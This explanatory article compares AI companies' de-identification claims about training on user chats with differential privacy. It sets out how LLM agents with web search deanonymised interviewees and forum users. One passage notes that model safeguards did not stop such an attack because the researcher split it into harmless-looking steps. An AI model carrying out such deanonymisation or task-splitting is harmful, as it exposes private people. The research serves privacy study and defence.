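# Differential privacy as a replacement for anonymisation claims about AI training on user chats

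## What AI companies do to chats before training on them

Differential privacy is a mathematical property of procedures that compute something from personal data. A procedure has this property if its output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how much the likelihoods can differ. Statistical agencies use differentially private procedures to publish census tables, and engineers can use them to train AI models.

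Companies that run chatbots usually describe their privacy protections in terms other than differential privacy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both train new models partly on users' conversations with existing ones. OpenAI tells users that it de-identifies personal data, and Anthropic tells them that it de-links chats from their user IDs. Neither description includes a numerical measure of the protection. How well a user is protected depends on how much of her conversation remains after processing and who could recognise her from it.

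### From the keyboard to a released model

In an invented example, a vet who runs the only large-animal practice on a small island asks a chatbot to help her write to her bank. She gives her name and email address. She says that she has Parkinson's disease, that her brother owns half the practice, and that they hope to sell it before lambing starts.

At this stage, the company stores the vet's message as an ordinary customer record, along with other data. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, the company collects prompts and uploaded files; the name, date of birth and payment details from the account; and the IP address, device and time of each request.

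Whether a ChatGPT conversation is used for training depends mainly on the user's settings. OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations to improve it unless they opt out, according to its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on 13 March. An opt-out applies to new conversations. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default, and it does not train on Temporary Chats, which are kept out of the user's history.

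Under a rule change announced in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company may use consumer chats and coding sessions for training "if you choose to allow us to". The change was first dated 28 September 2025, then moved to 8 October. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause of the privacy policy that words the same rule as an opt-out, permitting training "unless you opt out through your account settings". Other routes into training include a safety flag on the conversation and feedback through the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, according to Anthropic's undated help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*.

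According to OpenAI's chart *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* (August 2025), the company separates conversations from user accounts, filters out identifying information, and runs a purpose-built tool over training data to find and mask personal details. Anthropic also removes the link to the user's ID and filters what it regards as sensitive.

Companies then convert the text into tokens, chunks of a few characters each. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. In post-training, companies use examples of good answers and people's ratings to steer the model towards being useful and safe. Anthropic's training policy for people without an account lets it use the same material at more than one stage and again for newer versions of its models, so one conversation can affect several models over several years.

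Anyone with access to a released model can send it prompts. Anthropic writes that its models "do not store text like a database", which is true but incomplete, because language models can memorise some passages and repeat them. Both companies therefore train their models to avoid disclosing personal data.

If the vet later deletes the message, OpenAI will remove it from its systems within 30 days, but it keeps any copy it has already de-identified and disassociated from her account for model improvement. Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training.

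### How the companies word it

The table sets the companies' phrases beside the uses to which they apply.

| Text and date | Use | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Europe policy, 24 August 2026 | Usage analysis, new features, research | Aggregates or de-identifies personal data "so that it no longer identifies you" |
| OpenAI, Europe policy, 24 August 2026 | Training | "may use Content you provide us", with an opt-out |
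| OpenAI, help page, 13 March 2026 | Training | Takes "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in training datasets |
| OpenAI, privacy chart, August 2025 | Training | Separates chats from accounts "so that training data is not linked to individuals" |
| Anthropic, help page, undated | Training | De-links chats from the user ID; uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data" |

OpenAI's strongest phrase appears in a sentence about analytics. The sentence opens with "We also" and describes something OpenAI does with de-identified data in addition to its other uses. It does not commit the company to training only on de-identified data. A reader can stretch it to cover training, because it refers back to a list of purposes that includes improving the services, and the following paragraph gives training as an example of improvement. Where OpenAI writes about training datasets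 directly, on the March help page, it commits only to reducing the personal information in them.

The same sentence appears in the 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026). ConductAtlas records a later US revision, effective 10 September. In both the US and Europe texts, OpenAI adds that it will not try to re-identify the data unless the law requires it. This promise binds only OpenAI, so it does not stop a thief or a contractor who gets hold of the same text from trying.

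An earlier version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 4 June, has a table of legal bases that lists user content and account information among the personal data OpenAI processes to improve its services, including through training. This shows that OpenAI was handling personal data during at least part of the process. It does not establish how OpenAI classifies the text after filtering, because collecting and filtering the text also require a legal basis.

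Anthropic claims less. It describes de-linking, filtering and obfuscating data, which a company can truthfully report doing without claiming anything about whether the result can still be traced to someone. Its help page does not specify which data count as sensitive. The sentence on de-linking covers chats that users have allowed it to use, and Anthropic gives no matching assurance there for conversations used for training because they were flagged for safety. In its summary of changes to the latest privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic repeats only that users can control whether their conversations are used for training.

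King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of such texts in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They started with the main privacy policies of six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as of May 2025, followed links to subsidiary policies and help pages, and opened new accounts to collect what users see when they sign up. This gave them 28 documents. They based their coding scheme on the principles of the California Consumer Privacy Act, and added some elements of EU law and new categories for practices that neither covers, such as using chats as training data. Team members coded the documents by hand, and a second member checked each person's work. They did not use language models for the coding because they did not trust the models' accuracy.

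King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface, and their table marks the company "Not Specified". Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic indicated that they may de-identify personal data used in training, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not state whether they do. Only Microsoft named particular details that it removes from chats before training, including names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers. None of the policies made clear when, or whether, a developer unlinks stored chats from the user's identity.

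King and colleagues also quote a sentence from Anthropic's privacy policy at the time. It allowed the company to process personal data "in an aggregated or de-identified form" for several purposes, listing model training alongside analysing the service and studying user behaviour. The wording on Anthropic's help page improves on this by treating training separately. King and colleagues could only study what companies write, and some companies may filter more carefully than their policies disclose, and some less.

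### What each step takes out, and what stays

An identifier is any detail that can point to one person, either alone (such as a name, email address or account number) or in combination with other details (such as a job, town or illness). Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with a code, and someone separately keeps the information needed to reverse the replacement. De-identification removes or masks identifiers but keeps the individual records. Under EU law, data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, which depends on how likely identification is. Chats that a company has carefully de-identified may therefore still not be anonymous, because de-identification is a process that can leave people identifiable.

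De-linking separates the text of a chat from the user's ID. In the company's database, the vet's message is stored with her user ID, the time and perhaps her device. A program copies the text into a training set without the ID. The copy still contains every word she typed, including her name if no other step removes it. If the program replaces the ID with a random code, her conversations stay grouped, and a reader of the dataset can connect the letter to the bank with last month's questions about tremor medication. If it assigns no code, each conversation stands alone and reveals less about her. "De-linked" and "disassociated" could describe either design, and neither company specifies which one it uses.

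Masking changes the text itself. OpenAI has published a masking model called Privacy Filter, released on 22 April 2026 according to the website Wyldcode, and uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work. The model reads a passage in one pass and labels tokens in eight categories: private persons, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Software then replaces each labelled stretch with a placeholder.

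OpenAI's own example is a work email about a product launch. Masking removes the names, launch date, file number and contact details, but leaves the subject line, the mention of an earlier meeting and the revised timetable for a second-quarter rollout. In the vet's message, masking would remove her name and email address. None of the eight categories is meant for an occupation, a diagnosis, a family tie or a plan to sell a business, so the message would still reveal that the island's only large-animal vet has Parkinson's disease, a brother with a half share, and a deadline at lambing time.

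That result assumes the filter works perfectly. On a standard benchmark, Privacy Filter found 98.04% of personal details, which would leave about 19,600 in every million unmasked, and 94.04% of what it masked was personal. Chats may be harder or easier than the benchmark. OpenAI warns that performance varies across languages and naming conventions, and that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. It also says that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool".

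Aggregation thresholds are an analytics technique. To learn what people use its chatbot for, a company can run a program that sorts conversations by topic, counts the users in each topic, and suppresses or merges any topic that falls below a minimum, say 100 users. The vet's request is then merged into a broad heading such as "selling a small business", and a reader of the report learns nothing about her in particular. The minimum has to be a number of users, not conversations, because one person can have enough conversations to reach it alone.

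This is a much stronger protection than masking, but it protects only the report, not the conversations the company stores. It also cannot be carried over directly to training, because a language model learns from sentences and a table of counts contains none. Anthropic writes that its filtering tools for training derive from its work on privacy-preserving analysis. Techniques for spotting sensitive passages could well transfer to training, but a rule that nothing appears unless many people share it is harder to apply to running text, where almost every long passage is unique.

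### Evidence that the remaining text identifies people

The classic case of failed anonymisation dates from August 2006, when the internet company AOL published search logs that replaced each user's name with a number. Reporters at *The New York Times* traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia through her searches. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites the release together with Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth single out about 87% of the US population. Attacks in those years required either structured data or a person with the patience to read through the records. Experiments in 2026 tested whether language models could do that reading.

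Several of them drew on the same set of 1,250 interviews, which Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI interviewer had asked professionals about their use of AI, including 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 creatives and 125 scientists. These transcripts are about the closest public stand-in for studying what a chat reveals, since each is a conversation between a person and a language model.

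In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists from their 125 transcripts. One model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned a published piece of work. A second model, with web search, looked for publications matching each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. Li repeated the search until it produced no new top-rated matches. Seven transcripts had a top-rated match, and Li accepted six after reading the transcripts and publications side by side. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent the attack, because Li had broken it into steps that each looked harmless.

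Most papers have several authors, so matching a paper does not always identify the person. But some of the six were theses or dissertations, which have only one author. Li reported the findings to Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

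A month later Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran a simpler attack on 33 of the scientists. They turned each transcript into a profile and asked a model with web search to find the person. The model named 11 people and refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases. Lermen and colleagues judged the 11 matches by hand, accepting nine and rejecting two whose careers contradicted the transcript. They caution that nobody can fully verify the matches, because there is no list of correct names to check them against.

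The researchers tested the model on 338 Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn page, so that its answers could be checked. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and personal web addresses from the summaries. The model then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

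Lermen and colleagues also built a version that works without open web search and scales to large numbers of candidates. One model extracts identifying facts from a person's writing, a search shortlists candidates with similar meaning, and other models compare the shortlist in detail. The system answers only when its confidence score is high enough. They tested it by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

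Another of their tests is relevant to de-linking. They split the activity of Reddit users between a large film forum and several small ones, reduced each half to a list of film opinions, and tried to match the halves. When the two halves had one film in common, the system matched 3.1% of users at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of its matches were right. With ten or more films in common, it matched 48.1%. Film opinions are about as harmless as personal data get, but a large enough number of them made people recognisable. Scattering a user's chats through the training set, instead of keeping them together under a random code, avoids giving a reader that many details about one person.

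The main weakness of these tests is the choice of people. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has probably never tried to keep the two separate, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The tests therefore probably overstate how often cautious users would be identified. The researchers expect the low rate of wrong answers to change less for such users, since a well-calibrated system should abstain when it has little evidence. Some of the forum posts may also have been in the models' training data.

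*AgentDoxx*, from October, offers the best evidence on masking. Wen and Li first searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Li had earlier reported 25%, and Lermen and colleagues 27%, but those rates are higher mostly because they count only scientists who had talked about their published or past research. As shares of all 125 scientists, they are 4.8% and 7.2%. None of these rates can be applied to ordinary chats. The interviewer asked people to describe their work in detail, whereas many chats contain nothing more personal than a request for a recipe, and others mention a diagnosis and a family business.

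Wen and Li had no confirmed identities for the real interviews, so they then made interviews with known subjects. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, gathered facts from the public pages these people linked to, and had a model write an interview around each set of facts, with direct identifiers implied or redacted. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones; they were right 49.3% of the time. The five strongest of 15 model configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the subjects. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

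To test masking, Wen and Li sampled 143 interviews and used Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, to mask the named entities that remained. Average identification accuracy across 12 configurations fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one configuration still identified the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. The figures before and after masking are high by design, because the sample contains only interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the person. Masking protected about one in seven of these already identifiable people.

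The reason is that masking changes very little of the text. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters. People could be identified from ordinary phrasing, such as a role described together with a project and a span of years, which contains few names for a masking tool to find. Paraphrasing the masked text reduced average accuracy to 45.9%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%, and no configuration identified the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the text less useful for the company's purpose in keeping it.

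Wen and Li did not test Privacy Filter, which handles context better than older tools. A masking model trained to look for revealing combinations would do better still, and they trained a small one themselves. It redacted 2.64% of the characters and reduced average accuracy to 35.1%, which is a real gain, but about a third of the attempts still succeeded. Lermen and colleagues, however, cite a study by Nyffenegger and others in which language models readily re-identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Courts redact with some care, the people in their files often have little public presence to match against, and the models in that study were older.

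In all of these experiments, the researchers attacked text they already had. A company's training set is not public, so an outsider would first need a leak, a dishonest employee or a careless contractor, or would have to extract the text from the finished model. Direct access to the text is plausible. King and colleagues cite reporters who identified at least one person from chats that contract workers for Meta had shown them. But a high success rate against transcripts does not imply an equally high risk from a model trained on them, and the policies obscure this difference by using the same terms for both.

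People can become easier to identify from filtered text over time. Li observes that some of the interviewed scientists described papers still under review, which will be findable once published. The vet may be unidentifiable until the local newspaper reports that the practice is for sale. Chats are kept for five years and training material can be reused in later models, so a company that tells users its data "no longer identifies you" is predicting that future web pages and search tools won't make them identifiable.

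Lermen and colleagues doubt that differential privacy helps with any of this. They write that it was designed for structured databases and assumes attackers who rely on direct matching or statistical queries. They have a point about releasing transcripts, because a procedure that publishes each conversation in readable form cannot produce almost the same output when one conversation is missing. But the definition of differential privacy places no limit on an attacker's methods or outside knowledge. A trained model also differs from a transcript, because training computes it from a vast number of conversations at once, and a company can set a numerical limit on how much one person's conversations can change it.

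## The definition of differential privacy and what epsilon means

Randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, is a simple example of such a limit. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users have asked a chatbot about an illness they are hiding from their employer. In a common version, each user tosses a coin in private. If the coin lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

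A user who has asked such a question says "yes" with probability 3/4, because the first coin makes her answer honestly half the time and she says "yes" by chance another quarter of the time. The probability is 1/4 for a user who has never asked one. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the company can still estimate the share of users who have asked such a question. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 3,100 of 10,000 users say "yes", the estimate of p is 2 × (0.31 − 0.25), or 12%.

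Each possible answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of user as from the other. Epsilon is the natural logarithm of that factor, so here ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The company can choose another value by using biased coins. For any ε, a user tells the truth with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), where e is about 2.718. At ε = 1, she tells the truth 73% of the time. At ε = 8, she gives the wrong answer only about once in 3,000 surveys, which hardly disguises her true answer.

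Survey researchers seldom used Warner's technique, though talks on differential privacy often present it as a classic. Sarwate's *Dorfman, Warner, and the (false) stories we tell* cites a 2015 review that found only a handful of published studies that used it. The earliest, from 1976, measured how many deaths people in a Philippine province had hidden from official counts.

### The formal definition

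Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, extend the idea from a single answer to any computation on a dataset. The paper first appeared in 2006, when Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith still used the name "indistinguishability". In the form that most people now use, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs:

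Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is any procedure that turns data into an output, such as a program that counts conversations or trains a model. D and D′ are neighbours if they are identical except that one also contains one person's data. (A later section covers how a company has to decide what counts as one person's data.) S is any group of outputs, such as "all counts above 400" or "all models that complete the vet's name with her diagnosis". The symbol ∈ means "is in", so the left side is the probability that the procedure, run on D, gives an output in S. The inequality has to hold with D and D′ in either order, so adding one person's data can neither raise nor lower a probability by more than the limit.

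The probabilities in the definition come only from random numbers that the procedure draws. A procedure without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it gives the same output for every dataset.

In the original definition, δ is zero. This is very strict because an output that is impossible without the vet's data must also be impossible with it. Dwork (2011) notes in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that this rules out showing anyone the raw data. A second paper from 2006 added δ, which allows a small departure from the limit that ε sets.

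The departure can be serious for the person it affects. A program that publishes each user's full chat history with a probability of one in a million satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, yet in a service with ten million users it would expose about ten people. Dwork and colleagues discuss a program of this kind and reject the "lottery" philosophy behind it. The usual ways of adding noise do not fail so badly, but the definition alone allows such a program, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

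### A property of the procedure

Differential privacy describes the procedure that produced an output, so nobody can confirm it by looking at the output alone. This differs from calling a dataset "anonymous", which someone judges by examining the file to see whether anybody in it is identifiable.

*Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), uses an example to show that what a result discloses depends on how it was computed. A school employee wants to publish a representative grade average for the ninth grade. If she publishes 3.5 because it is the average of the first student in the alphabet, she discloses that student's average exactly, even though the number looks harmless. She could instead combine the most common first name, the most common surname, the average age and the average grade, which gives "John Smith", aged fourteen, with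 an average of 3.1. This looks like a student's record, but it reveals nothing about the real John Smith who joins the class a week later, because his grades weren't used to compute it.

To claim differential privacy, a company therefore has to show that its training program adds enough noise in the right places. It cannot make a training set differentially private by masking more names, or certify a finished model by checking that it repeats no names.

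A differential privacy claim describes the probabilities of a procedure, so it stays true whatever other people later find on the web, whereas OpenAI's "no longer identifies you" can become false. The company can also publish the program and its ε without weakening the protection, but traditional de-identification often depends on keeping the details of the method secret, as Nissim and colleagues point out.

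### Turning epsilon into odds

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company used the vet's chats in some computation, and then she sees the output. By Bayes' rule, her new odds are her old odds times the ratio of the output's probability with the vet's chats to its probability without them. If δ is zero, differential privacy limits this ratio to at most e^ε.

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 1, which is a probability of 2.718 / 3.718, or 73.1%. At ε = 2, the maximum probability is 7.389 / 8.389, or 88.1%. At ε = 8, it is 2,981 / 2,982, or 99.97%. Because ε is an exponent, the maximum odds at ε = 8 are about 1,100 times the maximum odds at ε = 1.

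The definition also limits membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whose data a company used. The attacker's true-positive rate is the share of people in the data whom he correctly labels as "used". His false-positive rate is the share of people outside the data whom he wrongly gives the same label. "The attacker says 'used'" is itself an event that depends on the output, so the inequality applies to it directly:

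true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Dwork and colleagues credit the version without δ to a 2010 paper by Wasserman and Zhou. If the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, he can find at most 2.7% of the people in the data at ε = 1, and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Applying the same inequality to the people he labels "not used" lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

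| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest true-positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest true-positive rate at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.389 | 88.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 0.074% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 99.97% | 29.8% |

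The figures in the table are upper limits on an attacker's success when δ is zero, and a real attack may be much less successful. With a large ε, the guarantee no longer rules out the possibility that someone can tell whose data a company used, though this may still be impossible in practice. The last column shows that even ε = 8 gives some protection against an attacker who can tolerate very few false accusations.

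The table covers whether a company used someone's data. An observer who already knows that it did may want to know what the data contains, for example whether the vet asked about Parkinson's or gout. This means comparing two datasets that contain different versions of her data. Some definitions count replacing one version with the other as a single change, and then the limits in the table still apply. The definition above counts it as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the factor can reach e^ε × e^ε. At ε = 1, an observer's belief could then rise from 50% to 88%. Two companies that both report ε = 1 may therefore be promising different levels of protection.

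Nissim and colleagues show how a single factor of e^ε could affect an insurance premium. In their example, Gertrude is 65, has a $100,000 life insurance policy and is considering joining a medical study. If the study did not include her data, her insurer would use the published results to estimate her chance of dying within a year at 2% and would charge her $2,000. Based on the study's tests, her chance is 50%, so an insurer who saw her records might charge more than $50,000. If the researchers release only differentially private results with ε = 0.01, the insurer's estimate can rise to at most 2.02%, and her premium to $2,020.

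The same calculation gives a maximum premium of about $5,260 at ε = 1 and about $98,400 at ε = 8. The second figure is far more than her actual records would justify, so at ε = 8 the guarantee gives her no useful protection against a higher premium. Nissim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, an ε between about 0.001 and 1.

No value of ε above zero makes inference impossible, and at zero the output cannot depend on the data. NIST, the US standards institute, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) to help organisations assess privacy claims. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database.

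### What the guarantee promises

Dwork explains the promise through a study that finds smoking causes cancer. Mary, a smoker, takes part, and her insurer raises her premium after reading the study. The finding has harmed her, but it would have harmed her just as much if she had stayed out, because the researchers would have learned the same thing from everyone else. It may also help her, if it persuades her to stop smoking. Differential privacy aims to ensure that taking part adds almost nothing to the effects the study's conclusions would have on Mary anyway.

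The same applies to a model trained on chats. From thousands of users, the model might learn that people who ask how to steady a syringe in a trembling hand often have Parkinson's. A client who hears the vet ask that question could use the model to guess that the vet has Parkinson's. Differential privacy does not prevent this guess, which the client could make even if the vet had never used the chatbot. It does limit how much the vet's own chats can contribute to what the model reveals. At a small ε, every user gets roughly the protection of opting out of training without having to opt out.

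In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the stricter standard that a database should reveal nothing about an individual that people could not learn without it. Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet this standard, because observers have other information. Suppose a rival knows that the vet charges 10% more than the regional average. He can work out her fee from any survey that publishes the average, even if she never answered it. A survey could avoid this only by publishing nothing useful about fees.

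The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else an observer knows. Her existing knowledge is already reflected in her starting odds, and the output can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, however low or high they are.

A company wants to publish the number of users who asked about Parkinson's. An observer already knows whether each user except the vet asked, and she counts 411 who did. If the company publishes the exact count, 412, she learns by subtraction that the vet asked too.

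Dwork and colleagues show how to prevent this by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, in which larger errors are increasingly rare. The probability density of an error of size y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|), so changing the true count by one changes the density of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 users. Suppose the company publishes 412.3. The error is 0.3 if the vet asked and 1.3 if she did not, so this number is 2.718 times as likely if she asked. An observer who knew everyone else's data exactly and gave a 50% probability that the vet had asked would raise it to 73%.

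Information that appears later cannot increase the factor either, because further use of the output adds no privacy loss unless it returns to the raw data. This answers part of the doubt Lermen and colleagues raised about differential privacy. A language model with web search may find far more about the vet than a human reader would, but that information affects only the starting odds.

### The objection from correlated records

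Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *No free lunch in data privacy* (2011), challenged the popular claim that differential privacy protects people without any assumptions about the data. They argued that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data were generated. In their view, protecting a person means hiding evidence that they participated in the process that generated the data, and that evidence can exist outside their own record. For example, someone who joins a social network may cause their friends to connect with each other, and those connections remain if the network deletes that person's record.

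In an invented example of how much correlation can matter, ten people live together, and a disease is so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. A health agency publishes the number of cases in the household with Laplace noise at ε = 1. An observer guesses that everyone is ill if the published number is above five, and that no one is otherwise. The guess is wrong only if the noise shifts the count by more than five in the wrong direction, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The observer therefore learns whether any particular member is ill with 99.7% accuracy, even though the limit for one person's data at ε = 1 is 73%.

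The definition allows this because the datasets being compared differ in ten records. For a group of k people, the limit becomes e^(kε), which here is e^10, or about 22,000.

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, supported the objection with an attack on real data. Using records from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, they inferred a user's location from differentially private answers by exploiting her friendships. They wrote that differential privacy implicitly assumes that different users' records are independent. Their remedy adds more noise where records depend on each other, but the company must know how strong the dependence is, and they acknowledge that estimating this accurately is an open problem.

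McSherry, one of the four who introduced the definition, replied in the comments that it makes no such assumption. It limits what people can learn from the data a person contributes, but does not guarantee that every fact about that person stays hidden. In the household example, if one member withholds her record, the true count is zero or nine. An observer who sets his threshold halfway between them is still right 99.44% of the time, compared with 99.66% when her record is included, so her own record raises his accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. Protecting her completely would require suppressing information about her relatives as well, and McSherry doubts that one person always has the right to demand that.

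Mittal answered that records in social, communication and genetic data are usually correlated. Removing a person's genome from a database may achieve little if a close relative's stays in it. He warned that engineers who apply differential privacy without considering this may give users less protection than they expect.

McSherry is right about what the definition guarantees, and the Gowalla attack doesn't contradict it. But the objection does apply to a company that tells its users nobody can learn anything about them. His reply is also less reassuring when one person's participation creates other people's records. If the vet sends her brother the chatbot's draft letter and he pastes it into his own chat, removing her data from the training set leaves his copy in place. Whether the guarantee covers that copy depends on how the company defines the unit of protection.

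### Who adds the noise

In the central model of differential privacy, a company collects the raw data, runs the computation and adds noise before releasing the result. The noisy count of Parkinson's questions is an example. According to NIST, this model needs the least noise and so gives the most accurate results, but it requires people to trust whoever holds the data.

In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, as in randomised response. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains that because the company never receives a user's true answer, users are protected even if the data is intercepted or the company is untrustworthy. Developers have used the local model to collect statistics about web browsers and trending behaviour.

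The local model is much less accurate than the central model. In the survey of 10,000 users with ε = ln 3, the coin tosses introduce a standard deviation of about 87 in the estimated number of people who asked about a hidden illness. If the company instead held the true answers and added Laplace noise to the total at the same ε, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. With a million users, the local error grows to about 870 people and the central error stays at 1.3. As a share of all users, the local error shrinks as the survey grows, so the local model works best for simple questions put to very large numbers of people.

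A company could use the local model to ask whether users liked an answer. The local model is poorly suited to conversations, because an online chatbot has to receive the actual question to answer it. Adding enough noise to hide what the vet wrote would also ruin the letter she wanted help with. Training on chats therefore normally uses the central model. Its guarantee covers the trained model but does not protect the stored conversations from an employee or a thief who can open them.

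Users may not realise whether they are getting local or central differential privacy. *Models Matter*, a study of how to explain differential privacy to the public, reports that accurate expectations depend on which one a system uses, and that existing explanations fail to set them. A user who reads only that a company "uses differential privacy" cannot tell whether it has her raw messages.

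## Repeated queries to stored chats and to the finished model

The privacy risk from repeatedly querying a system depends on whether the answers come from the stored chats or from the finished model. A company's analysts might count how many users ask about an illness, sort conversations into topics every week, or run a new model on old conversations to see whether its answers have improved. Each of these is a query to the stored chats, and the privacy losses add up. Users query the finished model with every prompt they send, but if the company trained it with differential privacy, those prompts add nothing to the loss, however many they send.

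### How exact counts reveal one person's answer

Suppose four people on the vet's island use the chatbot: the vet, her brother, a teacher and a ferry pilot. The company publishes exact counts of users who have asked about tremor medication, but only for groups of two or more. The published counts are one of the two business owners (the vet and her brother), one of the two women (the vet and the teacher), and one of the three users under 50 (everyone except the vet).

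If the vet had not asked, her brother and the teacher must both have asked, and the count for users under 50 would be at least two. That count is one, so the vet asked, her brother and the teacher did not, and the pilot did. Anyone who sees these three harmless-looking counts can therefore work out whether each of the four people asked.

Raising the minimum group size does not stop repeated queries from revealing information about one person. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives the example of an attacker who asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Both groups can be huge, but the difference between the two counts still reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. Asking the same question twice can also be enough. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes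 an employer who asks a health insurer how many employees have a certain condition. The answer is 416 on the day before a new employee joins and 417 on the day after, which suggests that the new employee has the condition. A weekly report on chat topics could expose a new user in the same way.

The company could instead check each question against the earlier ones and refuse any that would complete an attack. Dwork and Roth argue that this is unreliable because a refusal can itself reveal something about the data. They add that if people can ask sufficiently complex questions, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether two of them form an attack.

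Approximate counts can also fail to protect privacy. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) studied a database that holds a secret yes or no for each of n people. An attacker asks how many people in various subsets have a "yes" and receives answers with some error. They proved that if the errors are too small, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of the secrets.

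*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker asks how many people in each possible subset of the n people have a "yes", and gets each count to within 5% of n. He then picks any list of yeses and noes whose counts are all within 5% of n of the answers he received. This list must be right for at least 80% of people. If it were wrong for more than 20%, it would be wrong in the same direction for more than 10%, for example by giving a "no" to people whose true answer is "yes". The attacker has already asked about exactly that group. Its true count is more than 10% of n and its count on the list is zero, so no answer could be within 5% of n of both, and he would have rejected the list.

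This version needs 2^n questions, which is about a million for 20 people. The second version needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and a computer can solve for the secrets efficiently. It works only if the errors are well below the square root of n, which for a million users is 1,000, or 0.1% of users. The attacker doesn't have to name anyone, because he can tell people apart by what he already knows about them.

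Some of the researchers attacked Diffix this way, a commercial system designed to answer statistical questions safely. According to the companion post *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, Diffix adds noise for every condition in a question, which protects against questions that list thousands of people one by one. The researchers still reconstructed data. The US Census Bureau ran a larger demonstration in 2018, which motivated it to adopt differential privacy for its 2020 census.

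Errors above the square root of n stop the efficient attack, but they do not guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues point out that a company could get errors of about that size by computing every statistic from a random half of its users, which could reveal everything about the people in that half. Dwork and Roth call the underlying limit the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, under which "overly accurate answers to too many questions" will destroy privacy. This limit applies to every method of protecting data, including masking and minimum group sizes. Differential privacy has the advantage that a company can calculate how much protection remains after each answer.

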